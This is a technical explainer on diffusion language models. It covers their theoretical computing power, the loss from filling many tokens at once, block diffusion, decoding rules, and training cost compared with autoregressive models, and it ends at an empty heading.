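The construction imitates a counter machine, a simple computer whose registers each hold a whole number and whose program is a list of numbered instructions, such as "if register 1 is zero, add 1 to register 2 and go to line 23; otherwise go to line 33". Two registers are enough to simulate any Turing machine. The point being denoised moves like the ball in a pinball machine, and its coordinates record the registers and the current line of the program. One more coordinate keeps the paths between instructions from crossing. The network supplies a force that pushes the point along grooves from one state to the next. Random noise could knock the point out of its groove, but wider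 grooves make this as unlikely as the designer wants. Unlike a proper diffusion model, the machine never converges to an answer, so it can compute for as long as necessary.

Neither extreme describes a trained model. In an essay of the same name, Liu calls the work "half-irrelevant for practice", since no trained network is exact and no training run would produce the pinball machine. He conjectures that real models behave more like the exact one. The later theorem by Liu and colleagues partly supports this conjecture because it tolerates small errors. The term with ε grows only slowly with T, so if ε is small enough, some fixed number of steps still keeps the total error below one half. Nobody has shown how large ε is for a large trained model on a hard reasoning problem, and it might be largest on such problems.

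### Masked diffusion with working space

Most text diffusion models start from blanks, and the theory is more favourable for these models. In *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Anej Svete and Ashish Sabharwal divide the model into a planner, which chooses which blanks to fill in each round, and a predictor, which fills them. Both are transformers. Their analysis also covers the common method of filling in the most confident predictions first, because one network can act as both planner and predictor.

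Given 1,023 blanks, such a model can solve the cups problem for 1,024 shuffles in ten rounds. It merges the shuffles in pairs, filling 512 blanks in the first round, 256 in the second, and so on until it fills the last one in the tenth. Each prediction needs only two earlier tokens and the table of 14,400 entries.

Svete and Sabharwal prove that masked diffusion models are equivalent to padded looped transformers, where each denoising round corresponds to a loop and the blanks correspond to padding. The diffusion model needs somewhat more blanks because a written token carries less information from one round to the next than a vector inside the network does. Their results assume fixed precision, so the complexity classes are built on AC0 rather than TC0. AC^d is the class of problems that circuits with AC0's gates can solve when their depth grows like (log n)^d.

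| Denoising steps for input length n | Problems the model can solve with polynomially many blanks |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | AC0 |
| In proportion to log n | AC1, which includes the five cups |
| In proportion to (log n)^d | AC^d |
| Any power of log n | NC |
| Any power of n | P |

With about log n steps, masked diffusion can do more than a chain of thought if, as is believed but unproved, TC0 is smaller than NC1. A transformer that writes log n tokens stays within TC0, while a masked diffusion model with log n rounds and n blanks can recognise every regular language, including those based on the five cups. This comparison is by number of forward passes, though, and the diffusion model writes far more tokens in those passes. For 1,024 shuffles, it writes 1,023 tokens, almost as many as a chain of thought that tracks every shuffle.

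Each type of model can also imitate the other, with some overhead. A masked diffusion model can reproduce a chain of thought by filling one blank per round. The general construction needs T + (n + T)² blanks for a chain of T tokens, or about 4.2 million for 1,024 shuffles (n) and 1,024 written steps (T). Nearly all of these blanks are used to imitate a causal mask, which diffusion models normally lack. A diffusion model with a causal mask would not need that extra space.

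### Why the results do not contradict each other

Svete and Sabharwal also prove a negative result, which explains the apparent conflict. If a masked diffusion model fills its blanks in random order, and its predictions are exact no matter which positions are blank, then it can compute only functions in AC0, however many rounds it runs.

In the cups example, a model that fills in blanks in random order may have to give the final answer in the first round, before it has combined any pairs. An exact model must get even this prediction right, so it must be able to solve the whole problem in one pass, which a network of fixed depth cannot do for long lists. Extra blanks don't help, because the model may have to fill in the answer before it has used them.

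A model that chooses the order in which it fills blanks never has to predict the final order from the bare list. It can be very bad at this and still solve every puzzle, as long as it combines pairs correctly and leaves the answer for last. This is a much milder inaccuracy than the pinball machine's, since every prediction the model uses can be correct. The model also needs working space, because without it there would be no easier blanks to fill first.

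*Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs (2026)* describes diffusion similarly, with a scheduler that selects which tokens to reveal and a denoiser that samples them independently. Tokens can depend on each other only through the schedule, the workspace and later rounds.

Sudoku shows how much the order can matter. *On Powerful Ways to Generate* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduces earlier results for masked diffusion models with 6 million parameters, trained on 1.8 million puzzles. The basic version solved 6.88% of the test puzzles. Another version, which first filled the cells where its best guess was furthest ahead of its second-best, solved 89.49%. Both had the same number of parameters and training puzzles, so the gain came from choosing which cells to fill first.

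The positive theorem proves that a good planner exists but leaves open whether training finds it. To merge in pairs, the model has to find the right two tokens among thousands, which requires calculations such as dividing a position by a power of two. The transformers in the theory cannot do these calculations, so Svete and Sabharwal supply the results along with each token's position. They say that learning to plan in this way is probably difficult for transformers.

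Many recent text models also lack the necessary space because they use block diffusion with fixed-size blocks. *LED* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a model stays within TC0 if it runs only about log n steps. With blocks of 32 tokens, ten rounds can fill at most 320 blanks, and the first round of the cups method alone needs 512. Fixed blocks can still make generation several times faster, but the speedup no longer grows with the length of the problem.

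### How many rounds a problem needs

The ten rounds for the cups are one case of a general rule. *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen, 2026) proves that a masked diffusion model can carry out any circuit of depth d in d rounds. The model reserves one blank for each gate and fills in one layer of gates per round. The network identifies the next layer from the pattern of blanks. The circuit may include random bits, so the theorem also covers generating random samples. An autoregressive model that writes out every gate needs one step per gate.

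A diffusion model can use fewer sequential passes than an autoregressive model and still do more computation. An autoregressive model stores its earlier results and computes attention for only one new position per pass, while a standard diffusion model recomputes every position in every round. In the cups example, ten rounds over 2,047 positions take 20,470 position updates, while a chain of thought takes about 2,048, including the prompt. The diffusion model does about ten times the work in about a hundredth of the sequential passes. Jiang and colleagues point out that the diffusion model can even be slower overall if the hardware cannot process enough positions at once.

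Some problems resist this kind of speed-up. Besides the Circuit Value Problem, Svete and Sabharwal list three that are P-complete:

- linear programming, which maximises a quantity under linear constraints, as when a factory plans its production with limited materials;
- Horn satisfiability, which asks whether a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C" can all hold together;
- deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given text.

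Unless NC equals P, which few theorists believe, no masked diffusion model with polynomially many blanks can solve all instances of these problems in a number of rounds that grows only like a power of log n. The grammar problem is P-complete when the grammar is part of the input, but Yang and colleagues note that about (log n)² rounds are enough if the grammar is fixed in advance, as it is for a particular programming language.

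Svete and Sabharwal overstate their case when they write that none of these problems benefit from the parallelism of diffusion models. In Rule 110, for example, each row of cells depends on the row above. To compute 1,000 rows of 1,000 cells, a chain of thought that writes out every cell takes a million steps, while a diffusion model can write a whole row per round and finish in about 1,000 rounds. The model cannot skip rows, so the number of rounds still grows in proportion to the number of rows, but the waiting time falls a thousandfold. The gain disappears only when each step depends on the one before and there is nothing else to do in parallel.

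### What free order and editing add

Unlike autoregressive models, masked diffusion models can write several tokens at once and in any order. To isolate the effect of order, Yang and colleagues compare two models with the same kind of network and the same blanks to fill, both writing one token per step. One writes in any order and the other only from left to right. They prove that the left-to-right model can reproduce the other's computation with a few extra layers and a text proportional in length to the other's. The left-to-right model writes each token with its intended position, as in "position 7: dog", and attention can then put the tokens in place.

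Generating tokens in any order therefore doesn't expand the set of problems a model can solve, although it may make good solutions easier to learn. The Sudoku results are consistent with this. An autoregressive model trained without a suitable order solved 9.73% of the puzzles, while one trained with such an order solved 87.18%. This is close to the 89.49% solved by the diffusion model, which chose its own order.

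Editing is more powerful. A plain masked diffusion model never erases anything, so every intermediate result takes up space until the end. Yang and colleagues prove that a model with room for S tokens cannot solve problems that need more than roughly S³ sequential steps, and that autoregressive models have a similar limit. Remasking removes the restriction by turning written tokens back into blanks. Revision replaces a written token directly with another. Jiang and colleagues calculate how much space each of them saves. Applied to Rule 110 with 1,000 cells and 1,000 rows, and counting one token per cell and one round per row, their results give approximately these figures:

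| Method | Sequential passes | Positions for the working |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Masked diffusion without editing | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| With remasking | 1,000 | 2,020 |
| With revision | 1,000 | 1,010 |

With remasking, the model keeps two rows, writing the new one next to the old one and then blanking out the old one. With revision, it overwrites a single row. The few extra positions hold a counter that records which row comes next.

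Jiang and colleagues also give a task that a model that can revise its output can do in two rounds, but a model that can't revise cannot do in any fixed number of rounds. The task is to produce a random string of n bits with an even number of 1s, with every such string equally likely. The revising model first writes a random row that ends in 0, such as 10011100. In the second round it replaces each bit with 1 if it differs from the bit to its left and with 0 if it doesn't, treating the space before the row as a 0. The result, 11010010, has a 1 wherever the first row switched between 0 and 1. The number of 1s is even because a row that starts from 0 and ends at 0 must switch an even number of times.

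A model without editing has to keep every bit it writes. Its last bits must make the total number of 1s even, so it has to work out whether the number so far is odd, which AC0 circuits cannot do. The proof also covers models that fill many blanks at once, by showing that on long strings, a round that starts with m blanks must leave at least √m of them for later rounds. Some blanks therefore remain after any fixed number of rounds.

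The separation is narrow because it assumes that the model has exactly n positions and that its network is limited to AC0. With n spare blanks, a plain model could write the random row there and put the finished string next to it. With majority gates, it could count the 1s. Revision helps here because it saves space, as it also does in a theorem by Zhou and colleagues. They show that a model trained with random replacement tokens, which can rewrite any position, can solve every problem in NC1 with a workspace of fixed size. For the cups, it could keep overwriting one token that holds the current order. But the theorem allows polynomially many rounds, and with that many rounds and enough blanks, a plain masked model can solve these problems too.

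### Any-process generation

Yang and colleagues extend editing to what they call any-process generation, in which the model can fill a blank, turn a token back into a blank, insert a new blank or delete one. The transformer needs only three extra outputs per position to control these operations. With polynomially many positions, such a model can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains P and is widely believed to be larger.

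Any-process generation gets its extra power from reusing the same space over a very long time. A row of 100 bits can pass through 2^100 states, so a short text can support an enormous search, but the search may need an exponential number of rounds. If the number of rounds is limited to a power of n, any-process generation stays within P, like the other methods.

The experiments suggest that editing can also help a model learn. On Sudoku, an any-process model with 1.2 million parameters solved 99.28% of the puzzles after training on only 100. It could fill in the easiest cell first and erase a failed attempt. Yang and colleagues took the competing models' scores from earlier work instead of retraining them under the same conditions, so the exact margin means little, but those models had trained on far more puzzles.

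In another test, a model with about 200 parameters had to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. It learned to look at the first two bits and delete any 0s among them, or delete both bits if they were 1s. Although it was trained only on two-bit strings, it gave correct answers at every length tested, because each deletion turns a long string into a shorter version of the same problem. This method takes many rounds, so it doesn't remove the limits on a single pass.

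The third experiment compared methods more directly. Models had to edit a graph until no path connected two chosen points, removing as few connections as possible. Autoregressive models trained to imitate the same editing process succeeded on 90.32% of graphs with four points, 43.04% with five and 0.30% with six. The any-process model still reached 99.92% on graphs with ten points. All three tasks have short, exact procedures that researchers can turn into training examples, so they don't show whether editing would help as much with open-ended questions, where no one can write down the right sequence of edits.

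Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence from larger language models. They found theoretical reasons to expect that models are harder to train when they can revise tokens freely, because they have to learn when to change a token as well as what to change it to. Their method, Lookahead Editing, therefore keeps ordinary masked diffusion for the final text and adds a draft that the model can rewrite several times before it commits to any tokens. They fine-tuned two existing models with seven and eight billion parameters. Averaged over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, the method scored 11.4 and 7.7 points higher than standard masked diffusion trained on the same data. The draft requires extra forward passes, so some or all of the gain could come from more computation rather than from rewriting.

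### Easy to sample, hard to denoise

Even a network that can run any polynomial-time algorithm within each denoising step may fail as a diffusion model, because removing noise can be harder than producing a sample from scratch. Montanari and Vu (2025) demonstrate this in *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions* with a simple kind of matrix. An example starts with a list of 10,000 numbers in which 1,000 randomly chosen entries are 1/√1000 or −1/√1000 and the rest are zero. Multiplying every entry by each entry, including itself, gives a matrix of 100 million numbers, of which a million are not zero. Generating such a matrix only requires choosing the nonzero positions at random, flipping a coin for each sign and multiplying.

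A diffusion model has to recover the table from noisy versions of it. According to a widely accepted conjecture, there is a range of noise levels at which this is possible in principle but not in polynomial time. Within that range, an efficient network can do little better than predict the average of all possible tables, in which every entry is zero or very close to it. When the network generates a new table, these predictions therefore don't move the sample towards any particular one. By the time the noise level is low enough for the network to recognise a table, the sample contains only noise.

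Montanari and Vu prove that some efficient networks come extremely close to the lowest training loss any efficient network can achieve, yet produce samples as far from the target as possible. They also prove that every near-optimal efficient network fails if its output changes smoothly enough with its input and it behaves correctly on pure noise. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Song, 2024) had already shown that the scores of some distributions are hard to learn from examples, even when the examples contain enough information. The problem Montanari and Vu describe remains even with unlimited training data.

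As with Liu's theorem, the failure depends on training the network to match the score. A network could instead use the random numbers from the first step to pick a table, then move the sample towards it. This would generate tables perfectly, but ordinary training would not produce such a network because it would be terrible at denoising. A developer who knew how the tables arise could also run diffusion on the list of 10,000 numbers, where denoising is easy, and do the multiplication afterwards. Montanari and Vu caution that finding such hidden structure from the data alone can be hard.

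## What is lost when many tokens are generated at once?

A masked diffusion model picks each token in a round independently of the others in that round, so each token can be reasonable while the combination is wrong. Researchers call this inaccuracy factorisation error. It comes from filling several blanks at once to save time, and it disappears when the model fills one blank at a time, so it does not limit what the model can write.

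### Good words in bad pairs

Suppose a text z contains k blanks. The correct way to fill them is to draw all k tokens from their joint probability, which assigns a value to every complete combination. A diffusion model replaces the joint probability with a product over positions:

p(x_1, x_2, …, x_k | z) ≈ p(x_1 | z) · p(x_2 | z) · … · p(x_k | z)

The network outputs one list of probabilities per blank, and the program draws from each list independently. A single list covering every combination of tokens would be far too large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, two blanks already have ten billion combinations.

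Suppose a model has to complete "She flew to ___ ___", and the only possible endings are "New York" and "Los Angeles", which are equally likely. A perfect network gives "New" and "Los" 50% each for the first blank, and "York" and "Angeles" 50% each for the second. If the model chooses both words at once, independently, each of the four possible pairs has a 25% probability, including "New Angeles" and "Los York". The model therefore writes a mismatched pair half the time, even though its probabilities for each blank are correct.

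The total correlation measures this loss:

C = H(x_1) + H(x_2) − H(x_1, x_2) = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Each word on its own has one bit of entropy, and the pair together also has one bit. Treating the words separately therefore gives two bits, one too many.

*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim et al., 2025) proves that no network can avoid this. If the model fills all blanks in one round, the distance between its output distribution and the true one (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is at least the total correlation. With several rounds, the minimum is the sum of the total correlations within each round, given what the model has already written. If the model writes "New" first, "York" becomes certain and the error falls to zero, but this requires a second forward pass.

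Kang and colleagues calculated the loss for simple operations on a list of n items. Copying a list loses nothing, because the input fixes every output token. Shuffling a list at random is much harder, because two blanks filled in the same round may receive the same item. For ten items, a perfect network that fills two blanks per round produces a valid shuffle only 25% of the time, and one that fills all ten at once succeeds about once in 2,800 attempts. For a hundred items, filling two blanks per round succeeds about 8% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion model, on these tasks, and its accuracy followed the formulas.

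A third task shows why a model's confidence can mislead. The model has to replace one randomly chosen item in a list of a hundred with the letter F. Each position is 99% likely to stay the same. A common decoding rule accepts every token whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 90%. Here it accepts all hundred original items at once, so the list doesn't change and the model fails every time. A threshold of 99% or more would work, but only by making the model write one item per round.

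The ten-round solution to the cups problem doesn't have this difficulty. Two earlier tokens determine each merged shuffle, so the 512 tokens of the first round have a total correlation of zero. Generating tokens in parallel loses nothing when the existing text determines each one, but it can make them inconsistent when several depend on the same unsettled choice. Even a mathematical question with a single answer can involve such choices, because there are many ways to write out the solution.

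### Fluent text and correct text

The number of rounds a model needs depends heavily on how one counts errors. *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model* (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares two measures. The token error rate is the perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each position. The sequence error rate is the probability that the whole text contains something impossible.

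For the first measure, their result favours diffusion. They consider n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the n − 1 tokens before it. The number of steps needed to get within ε of the best perplexity grows like (n − 1)/εⁿ, regardless of the text's length. For long enough texts, diffusion therefore needs fewer passes than an autoregressive model.

However, "long enough" can mean very long. The theorem allows an excess of 4ε · log|V| in the logarithm of the perplexity, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. Guessing tokens at random already achieves log|V|, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is below 1/4. The number of steps is then on the order of (n − 1) · 4ⁿ, which is 768 even for n = 4. *Breaking AR's Sampling Bottleneck* (2025) criticises this number as far larger than the length of the text. It proves a different bound, in which the error grows with the statistical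 dependence between tokens and about 1/ε steps are enough for a total error of ε.

The second result of Feng and colleagues is negative. They construct a hidden Markov model with only 16 different tokens. In this random process, an unseen state changes from token to token and determines which tokens can appear. For some constant C, a diffusion model that takes C · L steps to write L tokens produces an impossible sequence more than half the time, even if its individual predictions are nearly exact. The number of steps therefore has to grow at least in proportion to the length. Since a diffusion step usually takes more computation than an autoregressive one, the diffusion model loses its speed advantage.

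The two results are compatible, as the city names illustrate. A 1,000-token text might name ten cities, each either New York or Los Angeles, and a model might write both words of each name in the same round. The total correlation is 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per token, which raises the perplexity by only 0.7%. Yet only one text in 1,024 would have matching words in all ten names.

A calculation or proof is more like the list of names than ordinary prose, because later steps rely on earlier ones. One wrong number can spoil the answer while barely affecting the average. The sequence error rate is somewhat too strict for this purpose, since it also counts harmless slips and mistakes that a model may later correct. The negative theorem also assumes that the model fills blanks in random order, and it concerns one specially built language, so it doesn't establish that mathematical reasoning in English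 needs as many steps as tokens.

The experiments by Feng and colleagues agree with the theory. On artificial languages with texts of up to 512 tokens, diffusion models using about 64 steps came close to the perplexity of autoregressive models. But even with 2,048 steps they produced some invalid sequences, while the autoregressive models produced none. A diffusion model trained on web text and using 32 steps matched the perplexity of GPT-2 Medium on texts of 1,024 tokens and was 2.28 times as fast. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of a diffusion model with 1.1 billion parameters fell sharply when it took fewer steps than the answer had tokens.

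### Larger blocks and lower accuracy

Newer models are much larger, and most use block diffusion. Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested eight diffusion models on 58 benchmarks. For two of them, LLaDA2-flash with 100 billion parameters and LLaDA2-mini with 16 billion, they also varied the block size. Both models accept every token in the current block whose confidence exceeds a threshold, so a larger block permits more tokens per round without forcing them. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

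| Benchmark | Flash, 32 tokens | Flash, 64 | Flash, 128 | Mini, 32 | Mini, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4 | 96.1 | 62.9 | 94.2 | 89.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.6 | 96.4 | 95.0 | 93.7 | 89.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.9 | 86.8 | 42.1 | 80.6 | 76.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 94.5 | 91.5 | 72.0 | 85.4 | 72.0 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 82.1 | 74.6 | 50.8 | 62.5 | 34.3 |

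Zhong and colleagues blame the architecture because it has a separate output for each position, so a larger group of tokens contains more dependencies that the network cannot represent. The results on ZebraLogic fit this explanation well, since its puzzles consist of interlocking constraints and both models get steadily worse at them as the blocks grow.

Other rows don't fit this explanation well. The larger model loses more than half its score on MMLU and a third on GSM8K, but almost nothing on the harder problems of MATH-500. The smaller model has the same kind of output and loses only a few points on all three. Independent outputs alone probably wouldn't produce that pattern. More likely, the larger model handles blocks of 128 tokens poorly for some other reason, such as its training. Another model, openPangu-7B, also gave mixed results. When it wrote one token at a time in blocks of four,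 instead of several at a time in blocks of 32, its score rose from 18.9% to 67.7% on HumanEval but fell from 48% to 36% on MATH-500.

The same study found that LLaDA2-flash already varies how many tokens it generates per step depending on the text. The tokens it most often generates together are line breaks, punctuation, brackets and stock phrases, which depend little on one another. It also generated more tokens per step in correct answers than in incorrect ones, presumably because its predictions are more certain on problems that are easy for it.

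### The drift back to left-to-right order

Diffusion models can fill blanks in any order, but on ordinary text they mostly work from left to right. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model fills the leftmost blank when it is free to pick the token it is most confident about. A strictly autoregressive model would score 1. Dream-7B, adapted from an autoregressive model, scored 0.92, and LLaDA-8B, trained as a diffusion model from scratch, scored 0.73. Fast-dLLM, a popular method for speeding up diffusion models, raised the scores to 0.94 and 0.87. When the researchers forced a random order, accuracy on mathematics collapsed.

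Li and colleagues trace this habit to the training data. People write texts in which each sentence builds on the previous ones, and tests with a separate language model confirmed that earlier passages make later ones much easier to predict, both in web text and in worked solutions to mathematics problems. Further training on long worked solutions raised LLaDA's score from 0.73 to 0.81. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides independent support. Its masked diffusion model was trained to fill in random blanks, yet its loss on text was lower when it predicted tokens from left to right (3.171) than in random order (3.245).

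If the data are the cause, training on different data should help. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B on about 103,000 examples, each containing several independent solutions to the same problem, followed by a summary that picks the answer. The model has to advance all the solutions at once while answering. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same solutions in the usual sequential format. With four tokens per step, Dream-7B scored 60.9% on GSM8K after training on the parallel format and 46.5% after training on the sequential one. The difference was much smaller for LLaDA-8B, which scored 56.1% and 54.1%.

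Most of Dream's gain came from the data, since the retrained model reached 57.4% even with the ordinary decoding rule. Only part of the gain came from better parallel writing. With one token per step, where there is no factorisation error, the retrained model still scored higher, 83.6% to 78.0%. It also did better with three solutions than with one, so comparing several attempts evidently helps in itself. Going from one token per step to four still lowered the retrained model's score by 23 points, compared with 32 for the other model. The training data therefore explain only the smaller part of the loss in this experiment.

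### Measuring which tokens depend on each other

The loss in accuracy depends largely on the decoding rule. In tests by Li and colleagues, the original Dream-7B fell from 68.9% to 35.0% on GSM8K when it had to write exactly four tokens in every step. In *Measured Coupling for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, Oved and Wolf (2026) tested the same model on the same benchmark with a confidence threshold, which lets the number of tokens per step vary. The model averaged about four tokens per step and scored 75.0%, against 75.1% with one token per step. The two tests used different answer lengths, so the comparison is rough, but writing fewer tokens at once where the model is less confident seems to avoid most of the loss.

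A threshold considers each token alone. Oved and Wolf also measure how the tokens affect one another. For each blank i, the model has a favourite token and a margin c_i, the logarithm of how many times more probable the favourite is than the runner-up. The program then provisionally writes the favourite at another blank j and has the network recompute the margin, which gives c_i^(j). The difference is the coupling:

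Δ_ij = c_i − c_i^(j)

If "New" is the candidate for the first blank and "York" for the second, writing "New" makes "York" more certain, so the coupling is negative and the two words support each other. If the second candidate is "Angeles" instead, the coupling is positive, which signals a conflict. The program adds up these effects for every candidate, weighted by how likely the other tokens are to be written, and accepts the candidates whose confidence stays high enough. It tests only about a dozen candidates per step, inside the normal forward pass, so a step takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as with an earlier method that only compares the predictions at two blanks for similarity.

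For LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, the results were as follows:

| Decoding rule | Forward passes per answer | Accuracy | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per pass | 256 | 77.9% | 32.4 |
| Confidence threshold | 78.5 | 78.2% | 10.0 |
| Penalty for similar predictions | 65.4 | 76.6% | 8.1 |
| Measured coupling | 40.1 | 76.3% | 5.9 |

As a control, Oved and Wolf shuffled the measured values among the pairs of blanks. Accuracy fell to 40.1% with a similar number of passes, which shows that the measurements themselves matter. Every row used the same architecture and weights, so the differences come entirely from the decoding rule.

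The method doesn't refute the lower bound of Kang and colleagues. Testing a candidate looks one step ahead, which supplies the information that independent predictions lack. Always taking the top-ranked token also avoids the need to reproduce the full range of possible texts. On other tasks, the savings came with lower scores. Dream-7B dropped from 52.4% to 48.2% on HumanEval and from 38.2% to 35.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Oved and Wolf acknowledge that tokens can support each other and still all be wrong.

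Another approach is to accept some mismatches and repair them later. In *Multi-Turn Reflective Masking Elicits Reasoning in Mask Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2026) train existing models to blank out their own mistakes. If the model gives the blank symbol a higher probability than the token already in place, the program erases that token and the model fills the gap again. This could turn "New Angeles" into "New York". Zhang and colleagues report better results than standard masking on text, Sudoku and image editing after about five hours of training on two processors. Repairs take extra rounds, so the method is worthwhile only if mistakes are rare enough.

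### The cost of training

Diffusion models also take more computing power to train. Nie and colleagues found in 2025 that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times as much as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. A gap that large would be a serious obstacle to scaling diffusion up.

The gap exists partly because a diffusion model has more to learn. For a sentence of eight tokens, an autoregressive model learns to make eight predictions, one per token. A masked diffusion model may have to predict any token from any selection of the others, which makes 8 × 2⁷ = 1,024 tasks. Many of these tasks are also harder. Kim and colleagues prove, under a conjecture from statistical physics, that even some simple kinds of data can be masked in ways that leave blanks no efficient algorithm can fill, although predicting the same data in a suitable order is easy.

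Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models, with 19 million to 2.1 billion parameters each, to find out how much of the gap depends on the method of comparison. They asked how much more computing power each type of diffusion model needed to reach a given loss:

| Diffusion model | Computing power relative to an autoregressive model |
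|---|---|
| Whole text at once, averaged over random orders | 17.8 times |
| The same models, scored in the order they prefer | 12.8 times |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 times |
| Blocks of 32, with separate networks for finished and blank text | 7.8 times |
| Blocks of 8, with separate networks | 4.6 times |
| Blocks of 4, with separate networks | 3.0 times |

The first reduction comes entirely from correcting how the models are scored. The older studies averaged the loss over random orders of filling blanks, but in use the models first fill the blank they are most confident about, so scoring them in that order is fairer.

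The later reductions in training compute come from changing the model, and smaller blocks make it more like an autoregressive model. With one-token blocks, both would generate text in the same way. Much of the saving in training therefore comes from giving up some parallel generation. The scores also leave out factorisation error, because they are calculated by revealing one token at a time. A diffusion model that matches an autoregressive model's loss by using three times the computing power may still generate worse text when it fills in four tokens at a time.

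Wang and colleagues used one set of training hyperparameters and one random seed. They also fitted their formulas to budgets of at most 10²⁰ operations, far less than leading models use. The formulas predicted the size of the gaps almost exactly in a check at three times that budget, so the result holds at least slightly beyond the fitted range.

### When data are scarce

In the studies behind the factor of 16, the models trained on each text only once, so more computing power also meant more data. The studies therefore could not show which of the two a diffusion model needs. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separated them by training 200 models on small collections of 25, 50 or 100 million tokens, with each collection repeated up to 800 times.

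The autoregressive models led at first, then stopped improving and began to overfit, doing worse on new text as they learned the training text too closely. The diffusion models kept improving and overtook them. With 100 million tokens of training data, the best autoregressive model had gone through the data 50 times and the best diffusion model 500 times. The diffusion models also did better on a range of language tasks.

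To describe the diminishing value of repetition, the researchers use a formula from earlier work on autoregressive models:

D′ = U + U · R · (1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R))

Here U is the number of different tokens, E the number of passes through them, and D′ the number of fresh tokens that would be equally useful. The constant R, which determines how quickly repeated data becomes less useful, is about 15 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. A hundred passes through 100 million tokens are therefore as useful as about 1.6 billion fresh tokens for an autoregressive model and 9.1 billion for a diffusion model.

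This advantage comes from the same feature that makes diffusion models require more compute to train. Each pass blanks out different tokens, so the model has new predictions to learn from the same sentence. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by adding variation to the training of autoregressive models and concluded that exposure to many token orders accounts for diffusion's lead. Developers may therefore be able to get the benefit without diffusion by varying the order in which an autoregressive model reads tokens.

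This matters for scaling because computing power has grown faster than the supply of good text. Prabhudesai and colleagues cite a projection that public human-written text could run out by 2028. If data run short, a method that learns more from each token could be worth the extra computation. But diffusion needs more computing power to overtake autoregressive models as the amount of data grows, and these experiments used very little data. SlimPajama, the collection that Wang and colleagues used, contains 627 billion tokens, more than 6,000 times as many as the largest collection in these experiments. The advantage is therefore most relevant where data are already scarce, as in robotics and health care.

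## What does a model that combines the two gain?

Most large diffusion language models write blocks of text in order, the way an autoregressive model writes tokens, and use diffusion only inside each block. The combination makes them several times faster for a single user, usually with some loss of accuracy. It doesn't let them solve problems that a transformer with a long chain of thought can't. A related design handles text and images in one network, so it can produce both.

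### A transformer as the denoiser

A transformer needs few changes to become a denoiser. For text, designers remove the causal mask within the stretch the model is filling in, so that each position can draw on the text on both sides. For images, they cut the picture into patches, turn each patch into a vector and train the network to predict the noise in it.

Some designs also give the network the current noise level as an input. *Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower* (Reda, Kamalu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method borrowed from image generators, in which the noise level rescales and shifts the vectors in each layer. The method added 1.5 million parameters to a network of 30 billion and raised accuracy from 68.6% to 69.6% on code and from 80.6% to 81.3% on mathematics.

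Because so little changes, developers usually convert an existing autoregressive model instead of training a new one from scratch. *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists two conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Fast-dLLM v2 took about a billion tokens of further training, and SDAR took 54 billion.

### Writing in blocks

Plain masked diffusion has two practical drawbacks. The developer has to fix the length of the text in advance, and the network has to recompute every position in every round, because a change anywhere can affect the vectors everywhere else. Arriola, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Block Diffusion*, address both by splitting a text x into B blocks:

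log p(x) = Σ_b log p(x^b | x^{<b}), with b running from 1 to B

x^b is block b and x^{<b} is everything before it. The equation is the chain rule of probability, so splitting the text into blocks adds no approximation. The approximation comes from using a diffusion process to model each term. The model is autoregressive if each block is one token, and a plain diffusion model if one block holds the whole text.

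The model can cache finished blocks because it writes them in order. Attention uses earlier positions only through their keys and values, and these stay fixed once a block is finished because earlier blocks cannot draw on later ones. The program runs each finished block through the network once and stores its keys and values, so later denoising steps compute only the current block. The text can also grow until the model writes an end marker. A model that Arriola and colleagues trained on texts of 1,024 tokens wrote one of 9,982 tokens.

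Smaller blocks bring the model closer to autoregressive quality. On a standard collection of news sentences, an autoregressive model had a perplexity of 22.8. Diffusion models had perplexities of at most 28.2 with blocks of four tokens, 30.6 with blocks of 16 and 31.8 without blocks.

When each block is a single token, the training objective is the same on average as the autoregressive one. Yet in a shorter test the diffusion model scored 25.6, worse than the autoregressive model's 22.9. Arriola and colleagues traced the difference to random masking, which blanks half the tokens on average, so the model learns from half as many predictions per training step. When they masked every token, the two models tied. Part of the gap between the methods therefore comes from noisier training, and developers can reduce that noise by choosing the masking rates well.

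Blocks also have drawbacks. Each block has to wait for the one before, which limits parallel writing and prevents the model from filling gaps at arbitrary points in the text (*Set Diffusion*, 2026). *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) eases the limit on parallel writing by denoising the current block and the next one together.

### One answer, pass by pass

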